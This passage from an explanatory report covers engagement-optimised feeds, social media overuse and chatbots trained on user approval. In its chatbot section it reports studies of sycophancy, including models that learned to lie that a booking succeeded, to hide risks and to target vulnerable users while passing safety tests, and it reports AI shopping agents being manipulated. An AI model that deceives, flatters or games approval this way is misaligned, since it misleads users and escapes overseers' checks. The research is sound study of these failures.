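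The accounts people followed help to explain why switching the algorithm off didn't reverse its effects. Among people who had used the chronological feed, 11.7% of those who switched the algorithm on followed conservative accounts at the end, compared with 8.0% of those who didn't. Conservative activists accounted for much of the change. Following an account also adds its posts to the chronological feed, so the algorithm can still affect what people see after they switch it off. If the switchers had gone back to the chronological feed, the share of posts from conservative accounts would have been 9 percentage points higher than in the feeds of people who had never switched.

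This changes how to read a well-known result from Facebook and Instagram. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta replaced some users' algorithmic feeds with chronological ones. People used the platforms less and saw different political content, but their political attitudes and polarisation didn't measurably change. The experiment tested only switching the algorithm off, among people whose choice of accounts it might already have influenced, so it is weaker evidence that feed algorithms have little political effect than many took it to be. Gauthier and colleagues also found no effect from switching the algorithm off.

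The comparison isn't conclusive, because the people who had chosen X's chronological feed were older, better educated and more interested in news. Adjusting for such differences didn't remove the contrast between switching the algorithm on and switching it off, but these people may also have differed in ways the researchers couldn't measure, such as how much they wanted to control what they saw. The political effects also seemed to come from Republicans and independents, and X in 2023 differed from Facebook in 2020.

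Experiments in which people leave a platform altogether fit the explanation about followed accounts, because leaving also removes those accounts' posts. Gauthier and colleagues point out that deactivating Facebook in 2018 reduced political polarisation. But leaving removes everything else on the platform too, so the reduction can't be attributed to followed accounts alone.

### Time people would rather spend elsewhere

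People may like most of what they see in a feed and still wish they had closed it sooner. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) describes a 2020 experiment in which about 2,000 American adults installed an app that recorded their phone use. At the start, about 40% wanted to cut that use by more than a fifth, while 42% didn't want to change it.

The researchers first tested whether social media use is habit-forming. For three weeks, they paid a randomly chosen group $2.50 for every hour they cut from their social media use, which fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. Using it less made it easier to continue using it less. Six weeks after the payments ended, this group still used social media 12 minutes a day less than the others.

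To test for self-control problems, the researchers let another random group set daily limits on their apps, which took effect the next day. 89% set limits without being paid to, and the group's use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. On average, they were willing to pay $4.20 to keep the limits for another three weeks. People who could simply stop when they meant to would have little reason to pay for the limits.

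Allcott and colleagues combined these results in an economic model and estimated that self-control problems, made worse by habit, account for 31% of social media use, or 48 minutes a day. The model of impulsive and reflective selves describes this kind of unwanted time. The estimate was under 10 minutes a day for 22% of people and over 100 minutes for 13%. Participants also consistently underestimated how much they would use their phones, so they can't fully protect themselves by deciding in advance whether to open an app.

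People can overuse social media and still be better off with it than without it. Allcott and colleagues estimate that overuse costs American users about $20 billion a year, while estimates of a single platform's value to its users range from $50 billion to over $300 billion a year.

Cutting down also improves wellbeing only slightly. The paid reduction raised an index of wellbeing by 0.09 SD. People mainly reported better concentration, with no reliable change in happiness, anxiety or depression. In an earlier experiment, four weeks without Facebook had an effect of the same size. In a later one, five extra weeks without Facebook or Instagram improved a similar index by about 0.05 SD.

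The experiment didn't vary the apps' design, so it measured overuse but not how much of it came from optimisation. Participants also reported trouble exercising and saving for retirement, so people can have self-control problems without an optimised feed. But short-video feeds have spread widely since 2020 and may be harder to stop using.

### When higher use means lower value

In *The impact of behavioral design and users' choice on smartphone app usage*, Timko and Adena (2026) built three versions of a news app. The first was plain. The second added game-like features, personalised news and tailored notifications. The third had the same additions but let users adjust them or switch them off.

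*The Cost of Captured Attention*, from 190 Research Blog, compared three versions of an app. People used the plain version for just under five minutes a day, the adjustable version for about six and the full version for nearly ten. Yet people who had used the full version were willing to pay the least for the app. Among people with the adjustable version, 74% changed at least one setting.

A company that kept whichever version people used most would therefore have kept the one they valued least. This is good evidence that usage can be a misleading objective, but the experiment lasted only two weeks and used a modest sample of students. The full version also added several features at once, so the result doesn't show which of them made people value it less.

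Hostile posts can also raise engagement without making people better off. In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues used a browser extension to hide rude or hostile posts on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube from a random group of users for six weeks. One of the researchers reports in ProMarket that this group spent about 9% less time on Facebook. An index of engagement across all three platforms fell by 0.054 standard deviations. Some users spent more time on other sites instead, such as Reddit.

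Lower engagement might mean that people valued the posts they no longer saw, so the researchers also ran a survey experiment with 4,120 people that measured engagement and value separately. People who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to click through to the comments. The researchers also asked participants how much they would want to be paid for a future task reading similar posts. The results were mixed, but some toxic posts made people worse off by this measure. At least some posts can therefore attract clicks from people who would rather avoid them.

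*Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026), a later experiment by an overlapping team, studied 664 people on Facebook, X and Reddit. Hiding toxic posts for six weeks increased symptoms of anxiety and depression by 0.15 SD and loneliness by 0.34 SD. Hiding a similar share of posts at random had no such effect.

Most of the hidden political posts whose party the researchers could identify came from the user's own side. Hiding them may have reduced users' sense of company as well as their exposure to rudeness. People can engage with a hostile post because they value the connection, even if they dislike the post's tone.

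### The sleep reminder that increased late-night use

A campaign to reduce use can also inadvertently give an optimiser useful data. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studied a Chinese short-video app with over 400 million daily users. In spring 2022, the company had 28 celebrities record short videos telling viewers it was late and encouraging them to sleep. It raised these videos' ranking scores between 1 a.m. and 5 a.m. for a random 10% of users, and ended the boost for each user once one reminder had appeared.

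Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. About 18% of the first group saw a reminder during the campaign week, compared with 2% of the second. The first group used the app 14.75% more during those late-night hours and 2.18% more overall. Eight weeks later, their late-night use was still 3.6% higher.

In Luo and colleagues' explanation, the recommender had shown some users few celebrity videos, so it had little data showing that they liked them. Their responses to the reminders supplied that data, and the recommender then showed them more of the categories that celebrity fans tend to watch, such as games, anime and sports, even after the campaign had ended. The company had wanted people to hear the message, but its ranking scores were based on predicted actions such as viewing, liking and sharing, so a reminder that held a user's attention counted as a success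 whether or not the user went to bed.

This explanation fits both the lasting increase and the pattern across categories, but the changes in the feed were small. Games had the largest relative increase, yet their share of recommendations rose only from 3.92% to about 4.07% during the campaign. People who stay up later also see more of whatever the app tends to recommend at night, which could change the mix slightly without any learning.

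Users also became more likely to watch what the app recommended in almost every category. Luo and colleagues think the app got better at choosing videos within each category, but they can't rule out that the celebrities made people like the app more.

The experiment shows that a company can't assume a well-meant message will reduce use while the recommender still optimises for engagement. It doesn't show whether the extra viewing was good for people, because Luo and colleagues measured use but not sleep or satisfaction. People may have found videos they enjoyed more, or ones that were harder to stop watching late at night.

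### Products that people would rather did not exist

Someone with perfect self-control may still use an app she wishes nobody had invented. If all her friends arrange their social lives on it, being the only one to leave could be worse than staying. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), in *Product market traps in social media*, call this a product market trap. They tested for it by asking over 1,000 American college students to put a price on four weeks without TikTok or Instagram. The students' answers could lead to real offers.

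| Who leaves for four weeks | Average TikTok user | Average Instagram user |
|---|---|---|
| Only the user | Wants $55 | Wants $47 |
| The user, when the researchers also ask others on campus to leave | Wants $39 | Wants $37 |
| The user and all other participants on campus | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

The average TikTok user would have to be paid $55 to quit on her own but would pay $24 for everyone on campus to quit. She is therefore $79 worse off as the only one without TikTok than she would be if nobody on campus had it. The same calculation for Instagram gives $53. Students who didn't use the platforms would pay even more to remove them, so other people's use seems to harm non-users.

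When the researchers asked users why they stayed on a platform they wanted to remove, the most common answer was fear of missing out. It was the main reason for 76% of the Instagram users and 40% of the TikTok users.

Some studies, such as Brynjolfsson and colleagues' work on Facebook, measure a platform's value by how much money people would accept to leave it while others stay. This is a problem when people are trapped on a platform because everyone else uses it. Someone may ask for a lot of money because being the only one to leave would be so unpleasant, even if the platform hasn't improved her life. Her decision to stay may be sensible, but the harm comes from everyone's choices together, so better individual judgement wouldn't remove it.

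The size of the problem is uncertain. College students may depend on these apps more than other people do, and their answers varied with the question. When the researchers offered to remove TikTok from campus for four weeks, 60% of its users put a negative value on having it, but only 33% of users said in a survey that they would prefer a world without it.

A trap can also form without any optimisation, as when people buy expensive clothes because their friends have them. But Allcott and colleagues suggest that overuse may spread in a similar way. If one person's extra use makes it harder for their friends to stay away, a design that exploits that person's weak self-control also affects their friends.

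### Whether behaviour is more honest than stated preferences

Much of this evidence relies on what people say they want, and they may idealise themselves. People can tell a researcher that they prefer serious journalism without giving anything up, but when they watch celebrity gossip for an hour, they give up other uses of that time. For this reason, economists usually trust behaviour more than stated preferences. On this view, a platform that follows behaviour respects people's real preferences, while one that follows surveys gives them what they think they ought to like.

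Some of the evidence supports this objection. The young adults who arranged their own news feeds said they preferred high-quality sources, but they didn't favour those sources when engaging with posts. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), researchers interviewed people about what they wanted and built feeds from their answers. Participants preferred the feed built for them 40% of the time and the standard one 38% of the time. Either people described their wishes poorly or the system carried them out poorly.

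Participants in Milli and colleagues' study gave up nothing by claiming to dislike angry posts, so their ratings don't answer the objection. Neither do the stated values in Epstein and colleagues' study. *Compass* (2026) comes closer by also recording what people watched. In its field study, a tool that adjusted video feeds to people's stated preferences increased the share of viewing time they spent on what they had asked for. They watched these videos instead of just skipping them, but the tool had also shown them more of them.

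The experiments with real stakes give a better answer. The students in Bursztyn and colleagues' experiment had a financial reason to be honest about whether they wanted the platforms gone. In Allcott and colleagues' experiment, people set limits that blocked their apps. Setting a limit and scrolling past midnight are both behaviour, so trusting behaviour over words doesn't settle which one reflects what someone really wants. People's willingness to pay for the limit is a good reason to give more weight to the choice to set it.

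That answer has caveats. Allcott and colleagues guided people through setting their usage limits, and they expect that merely offering the tool would have reduced use by less. The payment of $4.20 for three weeks is also only 20 cents a day. And the 22% of people whose self-control problems add less than ten minutes a day already spend close to the amount of time they would choose.

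## Do chatbots trained on user approval weaken judgement?

Feeds mostly infer what people like from what they watch or click. Chatbot developers can also ask users directly, through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beside each reply, and train on the answers. Approval should be a better guide to good advice than time spent, because people can mark down a reply that wasted their time. But people may also approve of a reply because it flattered them, so training on approval could increase sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or good advice.

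### How approval enters training

Developers have usually paid people to compare a chatbot's replies and trained their reward models on those judgements. They can also train on ratings from ordinary users, which cost almost nothing to collect.

Approval also affects which version of a chatbot a company releases. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes A/B tests that compare versions by how users rate them, which of two replies users prefer and how they use the product. A company may therefore release the version that keeps people coming back, even if it never trained the model on retention.

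People can rate a chatbot's advice within seconds, but they may not learn for years whether it was sound, as with advice about a mortgage. Encouragement is pleasant immediately, while a correction helps later, if the user accepts it. Still, users notice many faults, and OpenAI says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

Developers combine several reward signals, so whether training favours flattery depends on how much weight each signal gets. Suppose a frank reply scores 0.8 for quality and 0.5 for expected approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If quality has 90% of the weight and approval has 10%, the frank reply scores higher, by 0.77 to 0.63. If the two count equally, the flattering reply scores higher, by 0.75 to 0.65. The flattering reply comes out ahead whenever approval has more than a third of the weight.

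### Training on simulated users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) was an early demonstration of how harmful training on user approval can be. The researchers started with a small Llama model that already behaved safely in almost all their tests. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. The researchers trained the Llama model on the best- and worst-rated conversations, had it hold new ones, and repeated this until the ratings stopped rising.

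They tried four settings in which the simulated users rewarded bad replies:

- Users wanted support for something harmful, such as taking drugs. The chatbot came to encourage them.
- Users asked for a ticket, but the booking tool failed. They disliked hearing about errors, so the chatbot began to claim that the booking had gone through.
- Users wondered whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The chatbot began to leave out the risks.
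- Users asked political questions that revealed their opinions. The chatbot came to agree strongly, however extreme the opinion.

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme as training went on. Google's Gemma models, including a larger one, also behaved much worse after the same training.

In the first setting, Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of users reward encouragement. The chatbot learned to encourage those users and give everyone else honest advice, because this earned the most approval. Suppose 98 users in 100 approve of honest advice and disapprove of encouragement, and the other 2 do the reverse. If approval counts as +1 and disapproval as −1, giving everyone honest advice scores 96, but a chatbot that can tell the two groups apart can score 100 by giving each group what it approves of.

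A developer who watched only the total would see a small improvement. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity also missed the problem, because the chatbot scored about the same as before training. Adding safety examples to the training data did little to stop the harmful behaviour. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the data worked better in some settings, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped lying and started talking users out of their trips.

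The researchers wrote the simulated users to reward harmful replies, so the experiment shows that training can find this weakness but doesn't measure how many real people have it. Williams and colleagues point to work from about the same time by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human evaluators' ratings led models to mislead those evaluators about factual and coding questions.

### The GPT-4o rollback

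A milder version of the problem appeared in a real product in April 2025, when OpenAI updated the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT. OpenAI reported in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days after completing the rollout.

The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In an early assessment, OpenAI said that this and other changes, including some to ChatGPT's memory, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This resembles the shift of weight from quality to approval in the example above.

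Before the launch, some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but users in the A/B test liked it, so OpenAI went ahead. None of its pre-launch tests specifically measured sycophancy, and the A/B test was a poor substitute because it also relied on approval. If training teaches a model to win approval it hasn't earned, the model will score better on a test of approval because of that fault.

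OpenAI's account doesn't separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes, and it covers the model's behaviour, not users' later decisions. Experiments on sycophantic advice provide some of the missing evidence.

### What sycophantic advice does to people

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than human advisers did. They also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. Other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong in every case, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time on average.

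The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being one of those authors and read a reply that either affirmed or criticised what they had done. In the third, they discussed a real dispute from their own past with a chatbot. According to Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint, one version of the chatbot was instructed to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as the opposite. The table shows the difference the affirming adviser made, on scales from 1 to 7.

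| Dispute | People | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined, with the reply's tone varied | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined, with the reply's stated source varied | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

People rated the affirming adviser's replies 9% to 15% higher for quality, and those who discussed a real dispute with it were 13% more inclined to use it again. Participants who thought a reply came from an AI trusted it less than those who thought a person had written it, but it influenced them just as much.

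In the imagined disputes, most outsiders thought the person should apologise, so advice that discouraged an apology probably made the decision worse. The real disputes are harder to judge, because some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. The experiments also had no neutral adviser and no group without advice, so part of the difference may come from the critical adviser making people doubt themselves. Cheng and colleagues had tried neutral replies, but readers often took them as approval.

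Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, did include a group without advice, and their results are much more reassuring. They gave 1,510 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how to invest money, how much to share with a stranger and how to estimate a tax bill. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either decided alone or first talked to a chatbot for about three minutes.

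The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, in that 62% of the considerations it raised supported the person's initial leaning. Yet people who started with opposite leanings ended up 0.22 SD closer together than without it, and their accuracy on questions with a right answer improved by 0.12 SD. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, 82% of whom predicted that the chatbot would push people further apart.

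This is probably because the chatbot also gave people useful information, and they allowed for its flattery. Suppose a chatbot usually overrates business plans by 2 points out of 10. When it gives a plan 7, an experienced user reads that as 5. If an update doubles the flattery, the same plan gets 9, but she still subtracts 2 and reads it as 7. If so, sycophancy does most harm when it suddenly increases, as it did in GPT-4o, or when users don't expect it. Conlon and Schwardmann tested the effect of a sudden increase with a chatbot instructed to make people feel confident in their leaning. It brought people's views together less than the ordinary chatbot did, but it didn't push them further apart than having no chatbot.

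The two sets of results are compatible because a chatbot can teach someone a lot about estimating a tax bill, but its only information about a quarrel comes from the person describing it. Moving closer together isn't always an improvement, since it is hard to say how much anyone ought to share with a stranger. The gain in accuracy is therefore better evidence that the advice helped.

Sycophancy can also make the right answer harder to find. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, cite an experiment by Bo and colleagues in which a sycophantic assistant made it harder for people to correct their misconceptions in a technical task. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), 557 people tried to discover a hidden rule with a chatbot's help. Conlon and Schwardmann cite this study as evidence that AI may strengthen confirmation bias, the tendency to favour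 evidence for what one already believes.

### Whether people want more flattery

If people always preferred more agreement, training on approval would keep making chatbots more sycophantic. Naveed and Fain tested this by giving OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini different instructions. They measured how often it agreed with users' stated opinions, and how accurate its answers were when a simulated user kept arguing for a different answer.

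| Instruction | Agreed with the user's opinion | Accurate under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Put accuracy first | 54.8% | 81.9% |
| None | 71.7% | 59.6% |
| Put agreement first | 89.5% | 8.7% |

Nearly 400 people then used one of these versions, or a mildly sycophantic one, to discuss policy or improve an email. They rated the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the others, but rated the two sycophantic versions no higher than the one without instructions. The version they used had no detectable effect on how often they changed their opinions or on the quality of their final emails.

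Making this chatbot more accurate would therefore lower users' approval, but making it more flattering wouldn't raise it. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants even found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. Training on approval might thus increase sycophancy only to a moderate level.

People may want more agreement when the subject is personal. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), most people who could choose an AI to talk to about personal dilemmas picked a sycophantic one over more balanced ones. They chose it because the conversation was easy and they felt understood, not because it gave better advice. An average can also hide a minority who want much more agreement than everyone else, and training could treat them differently, as it did the simulated 2%.

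### What happens in real conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for harm in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week of December 2025. Two of the four authors work for Anthropic. The researchers had Claude models classify each conversation by its potential to give the user false beliefs, replace their moral judgement or take over their personal decisions.

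Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such conversations daily. Moderate or severe risk of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those about health, and under 1% of those about software. In most of the conversations that risked creating false beliefs, Claude confirmed what the user already suspected, and it rarely made things up.

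The researchers looked for actual harm as well as potential harm. In 0.048% of conversations, they found signs that users had adopted a false belief. In another 0.018%, users seemed to have acted against their own values, for example by sending a message that Claude had drafted and then regretting it. These figures are probably too low, because people who realise their mistake later may never tell the chatbot.

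In a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for harm got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. So did those in which the user appeared to have adopted a false belief. But conversations in which users had acted against their own values, many of which contained expressions of regret, got a much lower share. Users seem to give lower ratings when they notice a mistake before they rate a conversation, and to approve of some conversations whose mistakes they haven't noticed.

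This is only a correlation. Users chose which conversations to rate, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more careful reply. The share of rated conversations with potential for harm also rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but Sharma and colleagues can't tell whether this was due to a change in Claude, in its users or in who leaves ratings.

### Advice at work

Besides flattering users, a chatbot can undermine their judgement by defending a bad answer persuasively. Walsh, in *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users*, describes a study in which 72 Boston Consulting Group consultants used GPT-4 to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands to invest in. The researchers logged all 4,339 prompts. When consultants questioned an answer, GPT-4 produced more statistics in its favour. When they persisted, it apologised, flattered them and promised to be open, but kept its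 conclusion. It met further challenges with a wider range of arguments for the same answer.

This is almost the reverse of what happened in Naveed and Fain's tests, where pressure often led the model to the wrong answer. In both cases, the chatbot's response to a challenge is a poor guide to whether its advice was right. The researchers suggest that GPT-4 behaved this way because its developer had trained it to be engaging, but they had no differently trained version to compare it with, so the study can't show that training on approval was the cause.

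Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) measured decision quality directly in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*. They asked 320 people to judge from a few facts whether a student would pass a course or whether someone earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, which was right about 70% of the time. Some also read its explanation, written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

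People followed the prediction more often when it came with a neutral explanation, but their answers were no more accurate. An exploratory analysis suggests that explanations increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones, which would offset any gain in accuracy. The extremely persuasive explanations also slowed people down.

The researchers instructed GPT-4o to write these explanations and didn't vary its training, so this experiment doesn't isolate the effect of training on approval either. It does show that people can find an explanation convincing without getting any better at telling whether the answer is right. This is a risk because training on approval would reward the explanation anyway.

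### Whether developers have reduced sycophancy

Developers have good reason to prevent sycophancy, which has already forced OpenAI to withdraw a model. OpenAI said afterwards that it would change its training and instructions to discourage sycophancy, test for it before each launch, and treat it as grounds to block a release even when A/B tests looked good.

The results so far are mixed. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same 60 opening messages to 102 models from 17 companies and found no rise in sycophancy over time. That counts against the idea that companies are competing to flatter users, but the average model was still about as sycophantic as the ordinary chatbot in their experiment. GPT-5.4-mini, which OpenAI released well after the rollback, was still often wrong under pressure in Naveed and Fain's tests. Instructing it to put accuracy first helped a lot, which means much of the problem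 was its default behaviour rather than a lack of ability.

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether stronger optimisation leads to more harmful replies. They wrote 360 prompts that invited Claude to take over someone's judgement, and generated 32 replies to each. A reward model then picked the best reply from larger and larger sets. Anthropic had trained this model to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, which is a broader objective than user approval. The share of harmful replies among its choices didn't change much as the sets grew. But picking the best of 32 replies is weaker optimisation than full training, and in the experiment by Williams and colleagues, the worst behaviour emerged only over repeated rounds.

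## Can people, rivals and rules keep up?

A company can test a new design in a few days. People who think optimisation outpaces judgement assume that the public's defences develop more slowly, whether they come from experience, competition between persuaders or the law.

### Learning to recognise persuasion

In 1994 the marketing researchers Marian Friestad and Peter Wright proposed the persuasion knowledge model, in which people respond to a message by drawing on what they know about its subject, about the persuader and about persuasion itself. Sperber and colleagues treat vigilance as an evolved capacity, but people have to learn about particular tactics from experience, friends and the news.

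Recognising a tactic changes what it means to someone. A traveller who reads that only two rooms are left may hurry to book. Once she learns that the site shows the same warning for every hotel, she sees it as a sales trick. The trick works until she learns this, so the model predicts some lag before people resist a tactic. People also need spare attention to use what they know. Campbell and Kirmani found in 2000 that people busy dealing with a salesperson were less likely than onlookers to suspect an ulterior motive, unless it was obvious.

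Warnings are the easiest way to speed up this learning, but they often fail. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which AI-written messages still persuaded people who knew that AI had written them or that the messages might be biased. Sponsorship labels also did little to protect the book buyers in Salvi and colleagues' experiment. People can learn from a label that a message may be slanted, but not which parts of it to doubt.

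Teaching people what to check can work better. Sagarin and colleagues (2002) taught students to ask whether the authority figure in an advert was a real expert on the product. The students then found adverts with bogus experts less persuasive and adverts with real experts more persuasive, so they had become more discerning and not just more suspicious. The training worked best when the researchers first showed students that an advert had fooled them.

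Inoculation gives people practice with weakened examples of a tactic, such as a cartoon showing how a false choice between two options works. Lu and colleagues (2023) pooled 42 studies and found that inoculation lowered the credibility of misinformation by 0.36 SD and raised that of accurate information by 0.20 SD. Effects are smaller in ordinary life. When Roozenbeek and colleagues (2022) ran such cartoons as adverts on YouTube, viewers were about 5 percentage points better at identifying the tactic within a day.

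The benefit also fades. Maertens and colleagues (2021) had people play *Bad News*, a game in which players spread misinformation. Players who took regular tests afterwards remained more sceptical of fake headlines for at least three months. Without those tests, the effect was no longer detectable after two months, so people seem to need reminders.

Researchers disagree about whether inoculation makes people more discerning. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) reanalysed experiments on *Bad News* and similar games and found that players had mostly become more suspicious of true and false headlines alike. Simchon and colleagues (2025) pooled 33 experiments on various kinds of inoculation and found that people got better at telling reliable news from unreliable. Simple advice can make people both more discerning and more suspicious of news in general. After Guess and colleagues (2020) showed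 Americans tips for spotting false news, the share who rated false headlines as accurate fell from 32% to 24%. Belief in mainstream headlines also fell, but by less.

### Training against persuasive AI

Fan and colleagues tested whether knowing how chatbots work protects people from them. They built a 15-minute tutorial in which people act as a language model in training, predicting words, imitating good answers and choosing the reply that a reward model prefers. They compared 141 people who took the tutorial with 133 who watched a video on the history of AI. Each person then chatted with a chatbot that asked for a charity donation, tried to get money for no particular reason, or recommended a hotel.

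The tutorial cut the odds that the chatbot would succeed by an estimated 42%, though the true reduction could be anywhere from 4% to 65%. In the control group, 32.4% of people agreed to pay the chatbot that had no good reason to ask. If the average effect applied there, the tutorial would reduce that share to about 22%.

People who took the tutorial were less likely to agree to both the charity's request and the dubious chatbot's, so they may have become more resistant to requests in general. Among those who agreed to pay, however, the trained group offered more to the charity than the control group did ($72 against $62) and less to the dubious chatbot ($43 against $61), which suggests some discernment. But these groups were small, and everyone knew that no real money would change hands.

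It is also unclear why the tutorial worked. It raised people's scores on an AI literacy questionnaire by about 0.6 SD, but those scores didn't predict who resisted the chatbot. Trust in AI fell by about as much after the history video as after the tutorial, so distrust doesn't explain the tutorial's effect either. The researchers only tested people immediately afterwards.

### The cost of steering a recommender

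People who use a feed can also try to train it. In Shirali's model, the woman who wants calm music at work has to refuse her favourite singer often enough for the algorithm to stop recommending him. Suppose calm music is worth 10 to her each time the algorithm recommends it, and the singer is worth 8. A refusal costs her 8, and afterwards each recommendation is worth 2 more than it would have been. She recovers the cost after four more recommendations, so counting the one she refused, she has to look more than five recommendations ahead. In general, her planning horizon has to exceed

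calm / (calm − singer)

If the singer is worth 9 to her, the horizon doubles to 10. Steering therefore takes the most foresight when the tempting option is nearly as good as the better one, which is also when she gains the least from it.

A button that signals disinterest makes this easier. Suppose pressing it takes effort worth 1. She can press it every time and still listen to the singer nearly half the time, because the algorithm learns what she wants from the button as well as from her refusals. Her initial sacrifice falls from 8 to about 5, and the horizon falls from 5 to 3.5. She may not have to sacrifice anything if enough other listeners want calm music and would refuse the singer too, because the algorithm then recommends calm music from the start. The burden falls mainly on people who want something different from the majority.

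Shirali cites research suggesting that people adjust their behaviour to influence recommendations, but he tests no users himself. He also assumes that users know what is good for them and that the algorithm responds fully to their signals. The second assumption may not hold on real platforms. Loupia (2026), in *C'est quoi ces « rabbit holes » dans lesquels TikTok enferme ses utilisateurs*, reports that TikTok can keep recommending weight-loss videos after a user presses "Not interested". TikTok says it gives users "direct and intuitive control".

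### When rivals correct each other

Opposing messages can cancel out without leaving anyone better informed. Chong and Druckman (2010) found that competing messages cancelled out when people received them together. When days or weeks separated the messages, most people gave more weight to the latest one, because the effect of the earlier one had faded. A campaign that can afford to send the last message may therefore keep an advantage.

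Hearing both sides can also improve decisions. In experiments by Sniderman and Theriault (2004), people who heard opposing arguments together were more likely to take the position that matched their broader principles. Whether people's positions match their principles is a better indicator of decision quality than a change in average opinion.

*Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2017) explains when rivalry reveals more of the truth. In the earlier example, the prosecutor's best test leads the judge to convict 60 of 100 defendants, only 30 of whom are guilty. If a defence lawyer who wants as few convictions as possible can also run any test, she will investigate the 60 and prove that 30 are innocent, so convictions fall to 30. She can't gain by hiding guilt, because the prosecutor can expose it. In equilibrium, the judge learns who is guilty, and correct verdicts rise from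 70 to 100.

This result requires that the rivals want opposite things, that either can investigate anything the other can, and that the judge studies all the evidence. Gentzkow and Kamenica show more generally that, when persuaders are free to gather and reveal information in this way, adding another persuader doesn't reduce the amount of information revealed. But if the defence lawyer can afford only a few tests, or the judge stops reading after the prosecutor's report, many of the errors remain. The rival also has to be able to keep up, and elite debaters remained less persuasive than AI even after coaching.

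Competition for attention has none of these safeguards. Suppose two news apps compete for a reader's free half-hour. If one publishes a false but gripping story, the other could publish a correction, but the people who most need it are reading the first app. The second app may win more readers by publishing its own gripping story, because the apps are competing for readers' time rather than on accuracy.

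Rules can change what rivals compete on. If every lender has to quote the total cost of a mortgage in the same way, a cheap lender gains by drawing attention to that figure. Without a common measure, lenders may compete with low introductory rates, and the cheapest lender may struggle to show that it is cheapest.

### AI agents that buy for people

An AI agent that shops on someone's behalf could read every condition and compare every price without getting tired, so it would help guests avoid the pre-ticked hotel charge. When half the guests missed the £20 box, competition pushed the advertised price down from £80 to £70. If agents reduced that share to 10%, the advertised price would rise to £78, because fewer guests would be paying the charge that funds the discount. Guests who still missed the box would then pay £98 in total instead of £90. Agents that protect some people can therefore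 make things worse for those without one.

Early tests suggest that agents have weaknesses of their own. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) put shopping agents in a mock online shop and randomly varied the products' position, price, ratings and labels. The agents penalised sponsored products but favoured those in the top row and those the shop endorsed. When another AI slightly rewrote a product's description to suit the agents, the product's sales often rose substantially. In Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), agents tended to accept the first offer they received, so answering quickly helped a seller far more than offering better quality.

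These tests used models from 2025, and newer ones may shop better. Still, agents give sellers a new target to optimise against, one they can test cheaply and as often as they like. Agents may even be easier to persuade than people. OpenAI has reported that an AI persuader got money out of GPT-4o in up to 57% of its tests, while 32.4% of people in Fan and colleagues' control group agreed to pay. The comparison is rough because the persuaders may have differed and neither test involved real money.

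An agent also has to act in its owner's interest. If the agent's developer earns commission from sellers, the owner faces the same problem as the shoppers whose chatbot was secretly promoting books.

### What European rules address

The European Union has the most extensive rules on these practices. Its Consumer Rights Directive already bans the hotel trick by requiring traders to get express consent for extra charges, and a pre-ticked box doesn't count. As long as the authorities enforce it, such a ban removes the pressure on honest hotels to copy dishonest ones, and every guest in the example would pay £80.

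Other rules cover manipulation and addictive design more broadly.

| Rule | Status | Failure it addresses | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5 | Applies since February 2025 | AI that manipulates or deceives people into significantly harmful decisions | Small losses for many people |
| Digital Services Act, Article 25 | In force | Platform interfaces that deceive or manipulate users | Sellers that aren't platforms |
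| Digital Services Act, Articles 34 and 35 | In force for the largest platforms | Designs and algorithms that create widespread risks | Reliance on platforms' own risk reports |
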